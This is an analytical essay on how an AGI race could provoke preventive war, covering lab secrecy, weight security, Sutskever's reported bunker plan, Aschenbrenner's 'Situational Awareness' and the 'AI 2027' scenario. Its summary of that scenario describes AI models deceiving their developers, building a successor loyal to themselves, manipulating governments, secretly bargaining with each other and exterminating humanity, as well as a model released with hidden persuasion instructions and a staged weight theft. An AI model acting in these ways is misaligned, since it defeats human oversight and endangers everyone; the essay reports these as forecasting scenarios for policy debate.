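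A state can bring on a preventive war by concealing weakness, as Iraq did. Saddam Hussein's government had got rid of its chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, but it obstructed inspectors and left some doubt, partly to deter Iran. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. Iraq is an imperfect parallel, because it could not retaliate as China or the United States could.

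Openness is also risky if the laboratory really is close to AGI, because it would confirm its rivals' fears, so it matters what the laboratory shares. Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 model, argued in later work on openness in AI development that when laboratories share their methods, followers catch up and the leader has less room to pause for safety, although a monopoly by one group also becomes less likely. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals. A laboratory could follow this advice by publishing its safety tests and plans while keeping its training methods secret, which is close to what OpenAI forecast in its Charter. However, a suspicious government may not believe plans it cannot check.

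### Disclosure and security in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now publish more about the dangers of their models than about how they make them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company monitors its models for catastrophic risks, such as helping with biological weapons or improving themselves and escaping human control. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but changed this policy in April 2025. Some safety experts praised the company for voluntarily publishing the new version and making the risk categories clearer, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

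Some of this disclosure is becoming a legal duty. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents, and whistleblower protection. It now describes the safety of the most advanced AI as a matter of national security. By this it mainly means the old worry about misuse on a larger scale, that a model could help someone with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

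Companies also reveal some information about systems they have not released. For example, OpenAI shared figures from November 2026 on how often its internal agents succeed at research tasks, as the first section described, and AI companies warned the US government about weaknesses in some cryptographic systems. A Chinese analyst can learn from such announcements that American AI is speeding up research and finding cryptographic weaknesses, but cannot check how far this has gone. A government inclined to assume the worst may find this partial information more alarming than either full disclosure or silence.

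Guarding a model's weights is a separate task from deciding what to publish. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stability AI, an image-generator company, planned in 2022 to offer its Stable Diffusion model online for a while before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the online launch. When a company intends to publish the weights anyway, a leak only makes them public sooner. The companies that restrict access to their strongest models in 2026 have much more to lose from a leak.

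In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its most capable model. It required a second person's approval for sensitive access and limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, the speed limit would make a thief take longer to copy them and be easier to catch. Leopold Aschenbrenner has called for laboratories to adopt much tighter security than this. Anthropic designed its standard to stop criminals and most other hackers, but explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, the kind of attacker Musk had in mind in 2017.

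## Sutskever's bunker, 2023

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a group of new researchers that the company would build a bunker before it released AGI. The journalist Karen Hao reported this in *The Atlantic* in May 2025, in an article adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. She had interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees.

The technology news site Slashdot reproduces the passage in *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Sutskever was laying out a plan and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". A researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, adding that nobody would have to go into it. By then, he believed AGI was imminent, according to his former teacher Geoffrey Hinton and another person who knew his thinking. He had started to spend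 half his time on safety.

### What Hao's sources support

The account of this exchange comes from one researcher who was in the room. Two other people confirmed to Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but she doesn't say they were at this meeting. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”* presents them as witnesses to the exchange, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

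The evidence for why Sutskever wanted the bunker is weaker. Hao writes, without quoting Sutskever, that such a powerful technology would become "an object of intense desire for governments globally" and that the core scientists would need protection. She could be summarising what he said that day, what he said on other occasions, or what her sources took him to mean. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) presents this explanation as his reasoning, without qualification. The explanation does fit another scene from Hao's book, retold by a reviewer for Australian Book Review, in which Sutskever asked colleagues what would happen if bad actors cut off his hand and pressed it on a palm scanner to get at OpenAI's secrets.

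The researcher who recalled the exchange also told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group of people who believed AGI would "bring about a rapture". In some Christian traditions, the rapture is when God takes believers up to heaven. This was the researcher's opinion of what Sutskever believed, and nobody gave it as the reason for a bunker. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025) and Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* nevertheless described the bunker as a shelter for researchers from a "rapture". That makes the plan sound like a religious delusion, but guarding people who hold valuable secrets is an ordinary precaution.

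Religious language was common around AGI, though. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao describes how the people in Silicon Valley who feared AGI and those who wanted to hasten it both discussed it "with a religious ferocity". Sutskever seemed to his colleagues to belong to both camps. Some military writers have picked up the vocabulary too: Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University Press, proposes "techno-eschatology" as a philosophy of war for the age of AGI. (Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.)

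Sutskever does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story. Hetzner and Ivanova got no reply from him or from OpenAI, whom they contacted outside business hours, and Windows Central reports that he declined to comment. He has since supported a different part of Hao's account, that he was losing faith in Sam Altman by mid-2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified in May 2026 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board's vote in November 2023. This is some reason to trust Hao's sources, though it has no direct bearing on the bunker.

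Sutskever very probably talked about a bunker more than once, and he probably had governments in mind. It is harder to judge how seriously he meant it. Nobody has reported a site, a design or a budget for a bunker, or that OpenAI built one.

### What a shelter could protect

A government that wants AGI for itself would attack different targets from one that wants to stop a rival having it. The first would try to copy the model weights or capture the people who know how to train and control the system. The second could kill the scientists or destroy the data centres. Hao's phrase "intense desire" suggests a wish to own AGI, but the preventive attack that scholars worry about comes from fear.

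A guarded shelter would help most against kidnapping and coercion. But the scientists' families would need to be inside too, or an attacker could threaten them instead. A cheaper defence is to ensure that no single person can hand over the system. Anthropic requires a second person to approve sensitive access, so a kidnapper would have to coerce two people.

OpenAI chose cheaper measures like these. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company put fingerprint scanners around its offices and kept some computers off outside networks, after saying that Chinese competitors had targeted it. It also hired a security chief from the data company Palantir and brought Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, onto its board, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. These measures protect secrets more than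 people. A fingerprint lock even gives an intruder a reason to seize someone whose finger opens it, which was Sutskever's worry about the palm scanner.

The closest precedent for his plan is Los Alamos. In 1943 the US Army moved the atomic bomb's designers to an isolated mesa in New Mexico, fenced the site and censored their mail. General Leslie Groves told the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, not to fly and not to drive any distance without protection. No enemy kidnapped or killed any of the scientists. Germany and Japan seem not to have known the place existed, so secrecy may have protected them more than the fence did. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and a bunker full of AI researchers would also be vulnerable to spies on the inside.

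The bunker would also not stop the US government, which could take over an American laboratory by law. Hao's phrase "governments globally" includes Washington, which would be best placed to act on its desire for AGI.

Assassination is a more realistic fear than it may sound. In December 1944, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he seemed close to building a bomb, but concluded that he was not. Between 2010 and 2012, killers widely believed to work for Israel murdered four Iranian nuclear scientists in Tehran. In 2020, a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's past weapons work, although he was travelling with bodyguards. When Israel openly attacked Iran in June 2025, it killed more than a dozen scientists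 by its own count, many of them at home.

Iran put its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, while its nuclear scientists lived in ordinary flats. Sutskever planned to shelter the scientists, but a similar plan would not have saved the Iranians. Five had been killed by 2020 while going about their ordinary days, and the attack of June 2025 surprised many others at home, although Iran had not built a bomb. A bunker that researchers enter shortly before AGI's release would not protect them if a rival learned of AGI and attacked earlier, which might happen while the laboratory is still using it internally.

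The killings in Iran also did less to stop the programme than their planners must have hoped. Less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. Killing AI researchers would probably achieve even less once AGI existed, because the system could do much of their work. Before then, a small group with rare knowledge may be a tempting target, which is the best argument for protecting them early.

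The largest gap in the plan is that a bunker could shelter the scientists from a strike on the laboratory but would not protect the models, which run in distant data centres that are very hard to hide or bury. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is planning an underground shelter of about 465 square metres in Hawaii. OpenAI's data centre in the United Arab Emirates will cover about 50,000 times that area. Even if a company buried a data centre, its power lines and cooling equipment would have to reach the surface. In March 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb drifted across the Pacific and hit a power line that served the Hanford plant in Washington State, where reactors were making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The reactors shut down briefly, although nobody in Japan had aimed at them. Missiles have since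 damaged data centres in wartime.

The weights are easier to shelter, since a copy would fit on a few drives. A vault could preserve the model if a strike destroyed every data centre that held it. But the copy would be useless without enough computers to run it, and a vault wouldn't stop a thief from copying the weights from somewhere else. A bunker would protect the scientists better than any other part of the project, while the computers would remain exposed to attack.

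Moving a laboratory's core staff into a bunker could itself cause alarm. In the early 1980s the Soviet KGB feared a surprise nuclear attack and told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as unusual movements by officials and blood drives. If a laboratory had announced that its core staff would go underground before it released AGI, foreign intelligence services would watch for their departure. A rival considering a preventive attack might see that departure as its last chance to act.

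A shelter is better suited to civil disorder, especially trouble that passes within days or weeks, such as riots over lost jobs. The scientists could wait it out if their guards stayed loyal. The data centres would still depend on electricity and on technicians who had to travel to work.

A bunker seems nearly useless against a hostile AI. The people who understood the system best would be underground while it ran on the surface. They would need a network connection to try to shut it down, and the AI could use that connection to deceive them. At most, filtered air and stored food might help a few people survive an epidemic the AI had engineered.

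### Altman's preparations

"I prep for survival," Altman told guests at a party in 2016, less than a year after co-founding OpenAI, according to a *New Yorker* profile retold by Futurism. Huxiu reports that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. He first described the danger of a synthetic virus. He also mentioned an AI attacking people, and nations fighting a nuclear war over scarce resources, but not a war over AGI.

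Altman later played down his shelter. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in October 2023, he said that he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and that none of this would help if AGI went wrong. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that he had heavily reinforced concrete basements. He said he had been thinking about something better because countries were bombing one another again, not because of AI. Unlike Altman, who was preparing for himself, Sutskever wanted to shelter the core scientists of a working laboratory.

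Other rich people in technology have made similar plans. Huxiu cites the investor Reid Hoffman's estimate that more than half of the Silicon Valley billionaires he knew had prepared some kind of refuge. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some early Anthropic employees were considering buying remote land so they could leave quickly if AI went wrong. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) links technology workers' bunker purchases to rising fears about AI.

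Huxiu calls it a double standard to keep these refuges while arguing, as Altman did in October 2026, that society must tolerate some hacking, fraud and misuse to get the benefits of AI. The accusation is somewhat unfair to Altman, who has said that shelter would not help against AGI, but people who expect to survive a disaster do have less reason to prevent it.

The Oxford model of an AI race can show how large this effect might be. When two teams know nobody's capability and regard a rival's success as worthless, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose that shelters make a disaster worth 0.2 to each team instead of 0. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a hundredth, it still gains about a hundredth of *s* from extra wins. In the half of races it would have won anyway, each added hundredth of risk now costs it only 0.8 of a hundredth, because the shelter softens the disaster. The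 gain and the loss balance when

*s* = ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. Hardly anyone would value life in a bunker after the end of civilisation at a fifth of victory, so the figure is only an illustration. A shelter that protected against foreign agents but not against the AI would have no such effect, and Sutskever's reported reason points to that kind.

### Who has threatened developers

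The clearest threat to developers' lives so far has come from an individual. In the best documented of the 2026 attacks on Altman's home, a man went from the house to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where police arrested him as he beat on the front doors with a chair. Police say he threatened to set fire to the building and kill the people in it, and that he was carrying kerosene and details of where to find other leading figures in AI. Online, he had accused Altman and other executives of gambling with humanity's future. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Moderators of the forum where he posted had warned against violence.

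The suspect apparently wanted to stop AI rather than own it, so his motive was closer to a preventive attacker's than to the desire to own it that Hao describes. A bunker at OpenAI would have been little help because he went to Altman's house first, and guards at the homes of well-known staff would have helped more.

As far as anyone has shown, foreign states and companies have targeted secrets rather than scientists. Maginative mentions the US Justice Department's charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. At present, developers have more to fear from angry strangers and dishonest colleagues than from foreign commandos. This record is a weak guide to what would happen after AGI, since no government has yet had good reason to think that a laboratory had built it.

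### Sutskever's changing view of release

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence, or SSI. He told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until it had built one. This would spare it the pressure of selling products and keeping up with competitors. The plan went further than his 2016 email to Musk, in which he had argued for sharing less science as AGI came closer.

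SSI's plan to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence could make war either less or more likely. Foreign governments have little to notice when a company has no products. But a government that did find out would face a sudden jump from no product to superintelligence, and such abrupt change favours a preventive attack.

By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure about going straight for superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in the idea but gave two reasons why SSI might not do it. The practical reason was that the work might take a long time, and he put an AI that learns as well as a person 5 to 20 years away. He also saw value in letting people see powerful AI in the world, because they find it hard to imagine a system they have never encountered. He said that he now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and that even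 the direct route would end in a gradual release.

He also expected that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, rivals would start to work together on it, and governments would want to act. If he is right, gradual release would give states time to negotiate. It would also lead them to learn of the system and believe in its power, the second and third steps towards war, before anyone has finished building it.

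The interview also makes it harder to say when a bunker would be needed. Sutskever described superintelligence as a very quick learner, like a gifted teenager who has yet to learn a job, and said it would pick up most of its skills after people put it to work. Such a system would still be developing when it went on sale, so no single day would mark its release.

SSI may no longer be waiting to release a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that the company has raised $7 billion and employs more than 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and that some investors are thought to be pressing for a product. In August 2026, one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first language model within days. Experts cited by Globes believe the model can update its own weights as it reads. If so, a spy who copied the weights would get only what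 the model had learned by that day, though the stolen copy could keep learning.

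## Two forecasts by former OpenAI researchers

Two of Sutskever's former colleagues at OpenAI have published long forecasts of a race for superintelligence in which Chinese theft of American AI is a central danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the fictional scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. Both men expected AGI within a few years and thought that a lead of a few months might let one country dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep American research secret from China, while Kokotajlo has argued that keeping it secret from the public is part of the danger.

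### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI that is far smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents, according to Rose-Hulman's lecture slides, *Situational Awareness* (2024). Two months later, he published his essay of the same name (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, who he believed understood what was coming. People in Washington also read the essay, and Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it.

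Aschenbrenner's argument begins with AI that does AI research, which he thought could plausibly exist by 2027. He estimated that better algorithms make AI about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a gain of roughly 100,000 times over a decade. He claimed that hundreds of millions of AGIs could make a decade of this progress in a year or less, according to a summary of the chapter by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

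If he is right, a short lead would matter far more than it does now. Once ten years of progress fit into one, a laboratory three months behind would lack two and a half years of research at today's pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his conclusion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI well above it.

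Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead in AI would become a lead in weapons. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines robot factories that build more robot factories and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. With thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress, but thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would not need "godlike advances" to win.

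In this argument, the lead in AI opens up within months, but Aschenbrenner expects armies without superintelligence to be outclassed "within a matter of years". That delay would give a rival time to build more missiles, steal the AI or attack.

A lead is also worth nothing if the rival steals the technology behind it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes model weights from what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods for building a better model. He thought the methods needed protection first, because laboratories were already inventing them and an employee could pass them on in a conversation. He estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he thought US chip export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories. He predicted that American laboratories would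 leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

Aschenbrenner worried most about a theft of the weights just before an intelligence explosion. China could use the stolen AI for research and start an explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind. Both countries would then have to race with no time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two months might be enough to win the race but would leave far too little time to do so safely. He wanted the United States to have a lead of one to two years, so that it could spend six months, for instance, on making superintelligence safe.

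### What Aschenbrenner recommended

He thought laboratories could start with cheap improvements. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour, and AI companies could copy their methods. Once China made theft a priority, much more would be necessary:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases, including the centres that run finished models
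- researchers who work in rooms built for classified material, hold security clearances, accept constant monitoring and are less free to leave
- sign-off by several people before any code runs, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could protect the model weights adequately, since a company can't imprison people who leak. A security expert had estimated that even after a crash programme by the companies, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its first priority, and that reducing the chance to below 10% would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any laboratory, but it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where even a chance of stopping the most capable states required level 4.

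Aschenbrenner argued that if such measures slowed every laboratory by 10%, they would do the country little harm, although a laboratory that slowed down alone would be hurt. Companies might object to the slowdown, but he thought the United States would be better off extending its lead at 90% of the old speed than losing it to spies.

Aschenbrenner also complained that people in the laboratories agreed with him but did nothing. When someone raised security, they would say "of course, we'll all be in a bunker" and smirk. He wrote this almost a year before Karen Hao reported Sutskever's remark, which suggests that talk of bunkers was common in the industry, and perhaps partly a joke. Sutskever took espionage seriously enough to recommend a memoir by a defector from Soviet military intelligence, and Aschenbrenner passes the recommendation on to his readers.

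Aschenbrenner's historical model for secrecy is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi, who at first thought the idea absurd, not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, and Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed it. The switch was at most one cause of the failure, since Germany also spent far less on the bomb than the United States did. Fermi's result was a single finding known to a few people, whereas by Aschenbrenner's count thousands had access to the most important AI secrets. He answers that only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough.

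The essay leads up to a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project. *Situational Awareness*, a set of reading notes on the essay, reports that Aschenbrenner called this effort "the Project" and expected it in about 2027 or 2028. He seems to have expected military uses to come first, as they did with nuclear energy.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China and other rivals a deal once it was clearly going to win the race to superintelligence. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the civilian benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules against the technology's spread. He hoped this would prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort.

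The timing of this offer weakens the plan because it makes the commitment problem severe. If Chinese leaders did not believe the promise, their last chance to stop an American victory would come just as that victory became clear. An earlier offer, made while China could still retaliate, would be easier to believe but would require the United States to give up more.

### "AI 2027" up to the theft

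Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote internal reports on how the race for AGI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thought a specific hypothesis could be useful even if it was unlikely to come true.

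The forecast follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese leadership merges the country's AI research and starts to concentrate its chips in a secure zone at a nuclear power plant. Some officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. China's spies think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

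In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's research and might be able to break into other computers and copy itself if it escaped. OpenBrain cites the danger when it decides not to release Agent-2, but it also wants to focus on using it for its own research. The only people who know Agent-2's full abilities are its team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain.

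AI 2027 forecasts that China will steal Agent-2, an American AI model, in February 2027. In the scenario, the thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the model's weights from each of some 25 servers. Each piece is about 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to transfer at just under a gigabyte per second, which avoids an obvious rise in traffic. The whole theft takes less than two hours, and an AI that monitors the network detects it. The US President retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company, but they do little damage because China has cut its secure zone off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

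### Secret use, a weaker release and plans for war

By spring OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and again keeps the model for internal use. The company had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British learn nothing. New security vetting pushes out some foreigners, as well as people sympathetic to AI safety, who the company suspects might talk to the press, but it misses one spy.

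In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a weaker model that costs a tenth as much to run. OpenBrain wants to win back customers from smaller American companies, which have just released models nearly as good as the one it had in January. China plays no part in the decision. Outside testers, who have had Agent-3-mini for only a week, find that with some extra training it could guide amateurs in designing a biological weapon, though its safeguards hold as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers.

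In August, governments plan for war. OpenBrain's AI now makes its research 25 times faster, while DeepCent's makes its research 10 times faster. China is two months behind, and two months at OpenBrain's speed equal about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. It also considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to give OpenBrain its American competitors' computers. In Beijing, some officials want to steal the weights again, perhaps by breaking into a data centre. Others want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also proposes arms control, but US diplomats do not take it up.

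In September, researchers find signs that the next model, Agent-4, is working against them. The company's leaders hesitate to stop using it because DeepCent is close behind. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*, and allied governments discover that Washington had shown them only obsolete models. The story then splits into two versions, depending on whether a committee of officials and executives votes to keep using Agent-4.

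### Two endings without a war

In the first ending, the race branch of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November China is three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. During 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government that the other side is preparing terrible weapons, and both countries build robot armies. In 2029 they sign a peace treaty under which one jointly designed AI replaces both existing ones. The treaty is really a bargain between the AIs, and in 2030 the new AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers.

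In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside safety researchers, who prove that Agent-4 has been lying. The company shuts Agent-4 down and loses its lead as a result. The President uses the Defense Production Act to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. China now fears it can never catch up, and considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown.

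In February 2028, OpenBrain's new AI gives the President three options: hold back and let China win, race and risk a war that might become nuclear, or make a deal. He decides to race. In May he announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version with secret instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI. In July the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, and both sides begin to replace their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI.

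Fear of China explains many of the American choices, including the cyberattacks, the strike plan, the vote to continue and the President's decision to race, but not the most important decisions about release. OpenBrain would have good reason to keep Agent-2 to itself even without China, because the model is speeding up its research, and it releases Agent-3-mini to beat its American rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later variant by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, gives more weight to this domestic competition. China also steals Agent-2 in this version, but three American companies share the lead, and each refuses to slow down for fear of the others.

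### Who attacks, and what secrecy achieves

Aschenbrenner presents China mainly as a thief of AI secrets, and Russia, Iran and North Korea as lesser threats. In his forecast, the United States protects its secrets until it is strong enough to disarm its rivals, then offers them a deal instead of disarming them. In the forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, China steals first, the United States responds with sabotage, and both consider open force. The characters fear war, but it does not break out in either ending.

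The forecasts differ most on secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants it because it would protect the American lead and so leave more time for safety. In "AI 2027", China has a spy inside OpenBrain until August 2027, while secrecy keeps Congress, allies and outside scientists largely uninformed. As a result, few people are in a position to notice that the company's AI is dangerous. In the better ending, outside researchers help expose Agent-4 only after the leak has broken the secrecy. "AI 2027" includes that ending to show how things might turn out well, so it doesn't prove that openness would work in reality.

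Aschenbrenner was more concerned with when governments would recognize the importance of AGI than with when the public would. In "AI 2027", people learn in July 2027 that AGI exists, but they can use only a weakened version. They learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper in October. China steals Agent-2 five months before OpenBrain releases anything based on Agent-3, so the conflict is well under way by the time the public has the technology.

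In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025, Kokotajlo said it would be unacceptable for the public to find out six months late that a company had fully automated AI research. He also said that people at the companies talk about building "superintelligence first, before China", and then beating China. He pointed out that strong norms restrain countries from using nuclear weapons against their neighbours, but no such norm exists for superintelligence. If Chinese officials hear this talk of beating China, they have some reason to fear the outcome that Aschenbrenner recommends.

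### How the forecasts have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that "AI 2027" made for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July 2026 note raised the figure to "more like 75%".

A crude way to apply these numbers is to stretch the scenario's calendar from its publication in April 2025. The theft of Agent-2, set in February 2027, would then fall in about February 2028 at 65% of the pace, or September 2027 at 75%. Superintelligence, which arrives in December 2027 in the race ending, would come in about May 2029 at the slower pace or November 2028 at the faster. The actual delays would be less even, because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research.

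The grades cover almost none of the geopolitical predictions. The chapters on 2025 deal with agents, data centres and research, and mention China mainly as a competitor that OpenBrain wants to beat. China merges its laboratories in mid-2026, and the theft, the sabotage, the strike plans and the treaties all come later. A good score for 2025 therefore supports the authors' judgement of technology, but gives little reason to trust their view of how governments would react to it.

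The dates had already slipped before this grading. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when he began writing. By publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In September 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. He cited a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistants but believed they were faster. METR had also found that AI could do coding tasks that take a person about an hour. By May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests could measure reliably. That is still far short of the trend in "AI 2027", which by March 2027 reaches tasks that take a skilled person years.

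Aschenbrenner's forecasts are harder to score. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected soon after he published them that his case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, but that date has not yet passed. The 12 to 24 months in which he expected laboratories to leak their breakthroughs ended in June 2026, but a successful theft of methods might leave no public trace. Kokotajlo says security staff at AI companies have told him that their companies are probably "penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. That fits the prediction, but it is second-hand and doesn't show what, if anything, China has taken.

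### Would a short lead become military power?

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest objection to the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. In Rodriguez's interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two security researchers argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's weapons would not be enough. China has at least 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive, and few leaders would risk losing 30 cities. Some countries also have systems designed to retaliate after their command networks have failed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also repeat James Fearon's point that no attacker could rehearse such a strike. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world.

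Superintelligence might not change this quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines exotic methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, and concludes that they would probably miss some launchers, so dozens of warheads could survive.

Aschenbrenner answers that mass production would overwhelm any deterrent. Kokotajlo describes in more detail how production could grow so fast. A company with superintelligence would buy car factories and convert them to make robots, at first with unskilled workers whom the AI would coach through their phones. The robots would then build more factories. He sees no physical law against a robot economy doubling in a few weeks, since grass can do so on sunlight and a little water. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that countries have kept their deterrents safe so far because technology moved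 slowly enough for them to adapt, and that a sudden jump might not leave them time.

These replies make an eventual advantage plausible, but they don't show that a lead of a few months would be enough. Someone would have to convert the car factories, and the work would be visible by satellite. The story in "AI 2027" suggests that such a lead would not be enough. In the race ending, China is three months behind in November 2027 and frightened by the American lead, yet it builds its own robots and weapons and is still strong enough in 2029 to negotiate as a rival power.

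Amadori and colleagues call this line of thought the "dominance doctrine" and point out that it also assumes the winner will keep control of its superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a longer lead would make this possible. Kokotajlo expects that on the present course nobody would control it, in which case neither country would win.

### Can the secrets be kept?

Aschenbrenner warned against fatalism about security. He argued that China did not yet take AGI fully seriously, so American laboratories only had to stay one step ahead of Chinese espionage as it grew. But soldiers around a data centre and researchers who disappear into classified rooms could alarm China, just as a bunker might.

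Deogin (2024) objects more broadly in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the essay claims to describe a dangerous race but helps to create one by treating AI as a matter of national security. The objection is fair to the extent that officials read the essay and acted on it, though China had its own reasons to pursue AI. Vice President JD Vance has read "AI 2027". "AI 2027" states that neither of its endings is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo has called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path".

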